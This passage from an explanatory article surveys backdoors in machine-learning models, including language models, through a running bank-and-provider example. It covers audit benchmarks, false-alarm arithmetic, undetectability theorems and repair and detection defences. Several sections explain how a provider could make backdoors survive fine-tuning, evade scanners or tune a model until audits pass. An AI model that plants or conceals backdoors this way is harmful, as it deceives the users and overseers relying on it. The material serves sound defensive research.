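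*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger. None of them ever found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests even though nobody planted them.

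A simpler method did better. It ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by how often each one alone produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list. A real auditor would have to include it by luck or by trying every possible trigger. Trying them all is practical for one-token triggers but not for long ones, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million pairs and about $8\times10^{21}$ sequences of five.

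False alarms were also common. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe after a trigger, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most jailbreaks by measuring how each candidate changed the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse, but they still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract about a similar benchmark, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

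TrojAI ran tests of this kind for several years. Research teams submitted detectors to a government server, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which let them gradually tune a detector to the hidden models. The organisers kept a second hidden set to check for this.

In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Detectors that worked for images often failed for language, and adapting them took significant work. They also say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that auditors can still find fixed trigger phrases in models of up to 14 billion weights. Triggers based on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation are harder to find, and the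 Microsoft tests did not cover them.

The programme also found "natural trojans", triggers that nobody planted. For example, if most of the cows in a network's training images stand on grass, the network may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such a shortcut is a real fault, but finding one in an audit is not evidence of sabotage.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and an audit flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

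| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. A bank that cancelled its contract after every alarm would almost always punish an honest provider.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how suspicious the bank already was. If it had good reason to think there was a one in ten chance that Snoogle had planted a backdoor, two out of three alarms would be real. If a second audit with the same error rates also flagged a model from the original group, the chance of a backdoor would rise to 24%. This assumes that the audits make independent mistakes, but a model with many natural triggers could easily set off both.

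For half the alarms to be real at the original rate of one bad model in 1,000, the audit could flag at most about 0.09% of honest models. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is this low, its developers would need to run it on more than 3,000 honest models with no false alarms.

Trigger reconstruction gives the bank something to test, unlike an alarm based only on statistics of the weights. If the auditor claims that certain digits in the requested amount lead to approval, the bank can put those digits in 100 applications it would normally refuse. If the model approves all 100, the bank knows that it is unsafe to use, even if the bank can't prove that Snoogle planted the fault.

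A clean result lowers the risk of a backdoor only if the audit flags backdoored models more often than honest ones. In the table, 10 of the 94,915 models that pass have a backdoor, so passing lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This assumes a 90% detection rate, but the backdoors in published tests mostly come from known methods, planted by people who weren't trying to defeat that particular audit. If a provider who knows the audit can build backdoors that it flags only 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest models, a clean result doesn't change the risk from that provider.

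### How detection fits with the impossibility results

The undetectability theorems prove that certain backdoors in certain kinds of model escape every efficient audit, but not that all backdoors do. A scanner that finds 36 of 41 planted phrases doesn't contradict the theorems, because none of those phrases was hidden in the way the theorems require.

Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would usually be detectable, because spectral methods can find traces of the poison. Ordinary poisoning trains a model to respond to the trigger but does not penalise any traces this leaves. Detecting their Fourier backdoor with the same methods would also require solving the lattice problem that protects it.

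A provider can train a backdoored model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this against their own audit method and report that it did not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tested only one natural way of evading the audit. Three detectors based on trigger reconstruction did little better than guessing on a backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues designed around a hard mathematical problem.

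The signature backdoor is easier for an auditor with the weights to find, because the network must contain extra parts to check signatures. TrojAI left backdoors in a network's architecture out of its tests for this reason. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can easily compare the architecture with a published design and ask the provider to justify any difference.

How much an audit helps the bank therefore depends on who caused the fault. An outsider who slips poisoned documents into public text can't adjust the finished model to pass a scan, and a careless provider won't try to. An audit has a reasonable chance of catching their faults if it looks for the right trace. It also makes cheating harder for a malicious Snoogle, which would have to give up the easiest methods of planting a trigger. But Snoogle can run any published audit on its own model before delivery and keep changing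 the model until it passes. The bank can make this harder by keeping its auditor's methods secret, although Snoogle can still test its model against all the well-known ones.

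## Can a client protect itself without finding the fault?

The bank could also try to make the fault harmless without finding it. The researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 undetectability results, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

### Training the model a little more

The simplest approach is to train Snoogle's model further on the bank's own records. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The bank would hope to break the backdoor in a few such steps, using far less computation than training from scratch.

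In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can build a network that gradient descent doesn't change. Their proof concerns networks of threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. The provider puts three copies of its network side by side and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. The new network gives the same output as the original on every input, but it is about three times as large and has one more layer. Changing a single weight in one copy doesn't affect the output, because the other two copies still form a majority. The final unit compares the sum of the three answers with 3/2, and since that sum is always 0 or 3, a small change to this unit doesn't affect the output either. Every gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged, whatever data and measure of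 error the client uses.

A bank would probably become suspicious if training never changed any of the weights. Threshold units are also hard to train, because a tiny change in a weight hardly ever changes their output, so developers seldom use them.

The signature backdoor can survive further training less conspicuously. The bank can't produce a validly signed application, so its data never activate the signature check. If the check ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, the gradients inside it are zero on all of the bank's data. The training can then improve the loan classifier while leaving the backdoor intact.

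Backdoors that a network learned from poisoned examples have no such protection, but researchers who replicated *Sleeper Agents* found that fine-tuning did not reliably remove them. A bank that doesn't know the trigger can't test whether fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the bank uses the model. For each application $x$, the bank makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, runs the model $M$ on all of them and takes the majority decision:

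$$A(x)=\arg\max_{y\in\{-1,+1\}}\ \Pr_{\eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}[M(x+\eta)=y].$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority decision. Vafa presents a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), which guarantees that the smoothed decision stays the same for every application within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most $t$, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius $R$ is 0.64. The bank has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same decision, it can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.884, which gives a radius of 0.60.

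The theorem holds for any model, however Snoogle built it. The noisy copies of two neighbouring applications come from overlapping distributions, so the share that the model approves can't differ much between the two.

Whether this stops a signature backdoor depends on where Snoogle hides the signature. Hiding 400 bits in a picture by changing colour values by 1/255 moves the picture a distance of at most 0.08, well within the certified radius. If an application instead consists of yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, changing one answer moves it a distance of 1, and changing 400 moves it 20. To certify a radius of 20 with $p=0.9$, the bank would need $\sigma=15.6$, and noise that large would obscure the answers.

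Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a provider who knows the noise level can design around it. Snoogle can use an error-correcting code, which makes a message recoverable after part of it has been garbled, to build a trigger that still works in the noisy copies. To do this, Snoogle must be able to change the application by much more than the noise does.

The certificate guarantees only that the decision is constant within the certified radius, so the decision can still be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on a chosen input and on everything near it. If Snoogle wants the bank to refuse a particular customer, it can make the model refuse all applications that resemble hers. These applications are so improbable under the data distribution that the model's accuracy barely changes. Nearly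 all the noisy copies of her application then get the same wrong decision, so the bank obtains a large certified radius for it.

Smoothing can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Suppose the right rule is to approve loan applicants who answer yes to all five questions on a form, and the model reads any value above 0.5 as a yes. With $\sigma=0.5$, each yes has an 84% chance of staying above 0.5, so all five do so only 42% of the time, and the smoothed model rejects everyone. With $\sigma=0.25$, all five stay above 0.5 89% of the time and qualified applicants are approved, but the certified radius is only 0.31.

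Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that smoothing adds little error if the true answers and the data distribution vary smoothly, though the added error grows with $\sigma$. The bank can check this by measuring the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out data.

### Recovering one answer from several random ones

Smoothing fails against a corrupted neighbourhood because all its queries are close to the input under attack. Random self-reducibility, a method from the 1980s, replaces a question with random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

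Vafa explains the idea with a calculator that has occasional bugs. To find $595+1431$, the user picks a random number $r$, calculates $595+r$ and $1431-r$ on the calculator, and then uses it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of $r$ and takes the most common answer. This works if the bugs are scattered at random. But a malicious manufacturer could make the calculator wrong on every sum that includes 595, including $595+r$, so a defence against Snoogle needs each query, taken by itself, to be completely random.

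A client can protect itself without finding the fault when the correct answers are given by a polynomial. Suppose this polynomial, $f$, has $n$ variables and total degree at most $d$, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Snoogle supplies a model $M$ that is wrong on at most a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs, and may have chosen those inputs maliciously. The client wants $f(x^*)$ for a particular input $x^*$.

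1. The client picks a random vector $b$ and considers the line $\ell(t)=x^*+tb$, which passes through $x^*$ at $t=0$.
2. It queries the model at $\ell(1),\dots,\ell(d+1)$. Each of these points, taken by itself, is uniformly random.
3. Along the line, $f(\ell(t))$ is a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the single variable $t$, so $d+1$ correct values determine it. The client works out this polynomial and reads off its value at $t=0$.

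The chance that any of the $d+1$ answers is wrong is at most $(d+1)\times\frac{1}{3(d+1)}=\frac13$, so the result is correct with probability at least 2/3.

For example, let $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1x_2+5x_1+7$ modulo 101, and let $x^*=(2,3)$, where the correct value is 35. Suppose Snoogle has planted the value 90 there. The client draws $b=(10,5)$ and queries three other points:

| $t$ | Point on the line | Model's answer |
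|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 8) | 52 |
| 2 | (22, 13) | 66 |
| 3 | (32, 18) | 77 |

For any polynomial of degree 2 or less, the value at $t=0$ is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives $156-198+77=35$. The client never asked about $(2,3)$, so the planted 90 had no effect.

The model in this example could be wrong on up to one input in nine. If the client repeats the procedure with 101 random lines and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong answer is less than one in 1,000. This bound holds for every $x^*$, including one Snoogle chose because the model is wrong there. The client only needs to know that the model's average error is small enough, which it can establish by held-out validation. If the provider planted enough faults to affect the random queries, the model would fail that test. The procedure turns an average-case guarantee into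 a worst-case one because the client knows what form the correct answers take.

### Repairing a model for noisy data

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to data with imperfect labels in their 2024 paper. They call it oblivious defence because the client never tries to detect a backdoor. The defence succeeds if the repaired output is close to what the client would get from a "canonical" source of clean models, which does not depend on Snoogle's model. The output is then practically the same whichever sufficiently accurate model Snoogle supplied. The repair must also take far fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the client could ignore Snoogle's model and train its own.

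The paper's global method produces a whole clean model. It applies when each input is a form of yes-or-no questions and every combination of answers is equally likely. The correct decision must be close to a sum of parities, each with a weight of at least $\tau$. The client uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query Snoogle's model and list the parities with large weights. If the model is accurate enough, the list is the same whatever Snoogle did, because tampering can't remove an important parity or make an irrelevant one look important. The client then estimates the weights from its own labelled examples, so nothing Snoogle chose remains in the new model.

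The accuracy requirement is strict. For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem allows an error of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. A rule that approves applicants who meet both of two conditions has weights of one half, so Snoogle's model could be wrong on at most 0.17% of applications. An ordinary loan model with a 5% error would not qualify. The limit falls quickly for more complicated rules. For decision trees that apply up to 10 of 1,024 possible tests, weights can be as small as 2/1,024, and the model must err on fewer than 3 inputs in 100 million. The bank would need over 100 million labelled records to confirm that. But the method runs in polynomial time on trees of this kind, which nobody knows how to learn that quickly from random examples alone.

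The paper's local methods repair one answer at a time. They apply to quantities that are close to a linear function or a polynomial of real numbers, and the inputs must be uniformly distributed over a bounded region without dents or holes. For a linear function of $n$ variables, the repair itself needs no labelled examples and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning the function would take a number of examples proportional to $n$.

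With real numbers, the client must choose the points on the line more carefully. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, so points spread evenly along a line from the centre would not be typical random inputs. The method therefore chooses points near the boundary much more often. But these points are close together and far from $x^*$, so small errors in the model's answers grow when the client extends the line back to $x^*$. In the linear case they grow by a factor of up to $20n$. With 100 variables, the client gets an answer within \$1,000 of the ideal one only if Snoogle's model is usually accurate to 50 cents. Snoogle can also decide where in that \$1,000 margin the answer falls. A refined version reduces the growth of errors and uses some labelled examples to remove any systematic push up or down, but it requires that the noise in the true labels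 is not malicious.

For polynomials of degree $d$, the proven factor is $4(80nd^2)^d$, or about 41 million for ten variables and degree 2. A better analysis might reduce this, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the client must recover the true value from queries alone. They compare the polynomial that is zero everywhere with

$$h(x)=\left(1-\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^2\right)^{d/2}$$

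on a ball of radius 1, for even $d$. The two differ by 1 at the centre. With 10,000 variables and $d=4$, they differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about 2 in $10^{22}$ inputs. A model that is accurate for one is accurate for the other, so its answers can't settle which value is right at the centre. This problem doesn't arise modulo a large prime, where two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

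The security guarantee also fails if the client's assumption about how the correct answers are structured is false. No method of this kind can work efficiently for all data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Feldman that, for arbitrary input distributions, choosing which inputs to ask about gives a learner essentially no advantage over random examples. If the correct answers have no pattern, each query reveals only the answer for that input.

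The bank can't use these theorems as they stand, because loan applications are not uniformly distributed and nobody has shown that repayment follows a low-degree polynomial. In April 2026, Vafa still listed as open questions what structure such a repair needs, how well it works in practice, whether it can be combined with smoothing, and whether natural language has any useful form of random self-reducibility.

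### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

A client can also keep the suspect model and check each input as it comes in. An audit before deployment has to find a trigger among all possible inputs, whereas a run-time detector only has to check the input it receives. The bank could send any flagged application to a loan officer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

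1. The attacker chooses a data distribution $D$ and an original model $f$ from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a random input from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered model $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

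A class is defendable if some detector wins this game with high probability, even against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. For example, every model in a class might approve exactly one application and refuse the rest. An attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could pick an original model that approves $x^*$ and a tampered one that approves some other random application. In either case, the defender would almost always have a model that approves one random application and a different application that the model refuses, so it could only guess between the two cases.

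This game differs from the setting of oblivious defence in several ways:

| | Oblivious defence | Run-time detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the data distribution and the correct answers? | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the input under attack? | The attacker | Chance |
| What can the client see of the model? | Answers to queries | The full model |
| What does the client get? | A repaired answer or model | An accept-or-reject verdict on each input |

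For a class with VC dimension $v$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best detector with unlimited computing time fails with a probability proportional to $v\varepsilon$, up to the 50% that guessing would give. Their detector collects the suspect model's answers on random inputs and uses a learning method to predict, from those answers alone, what the answer on the new input should be. If the model's actual answer differs from the prediction, that is evidence of tampering. The detector repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority result.

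The samples must be large enough for a good prediction but small enough that they probably contain no altered inputs. Suppose $v$ is 100 and the tampering affects one input in a million. With a sample of about 10,000, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the sample has at most a 1% chance of containing an altered input. Voting allows larger samples and reduces the failure rate to on the order of one in 10,000.

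The prediction is reliable only for a random input. The theorem would therefore cover a fault aimed at an ordinary applicant whom Snoogle could not choose, but not the profile-cleaning service, in which Snoogle itself writes the altered application.

The detector may also take too long to run. An efficient detector exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn, but Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists for general polynomial-size circuits, under certain cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, so the other outputs give no clue to what the output at the trigger should be. The attacker then changes that one output and obfuscates the program to hide the change. Even a defender who has the full program and the trigger can't tell that the output was changed.

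Small decision trees are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A small tree has too few long branches to receive many inputs, so a random input almost always ends up on a short one. But a change that affects very few inputs needs a long branch to isolate them. The detector can therefore treat an input as suspicious if it reaches an unusually long branch, and checking this takes no longer than running the tree once.
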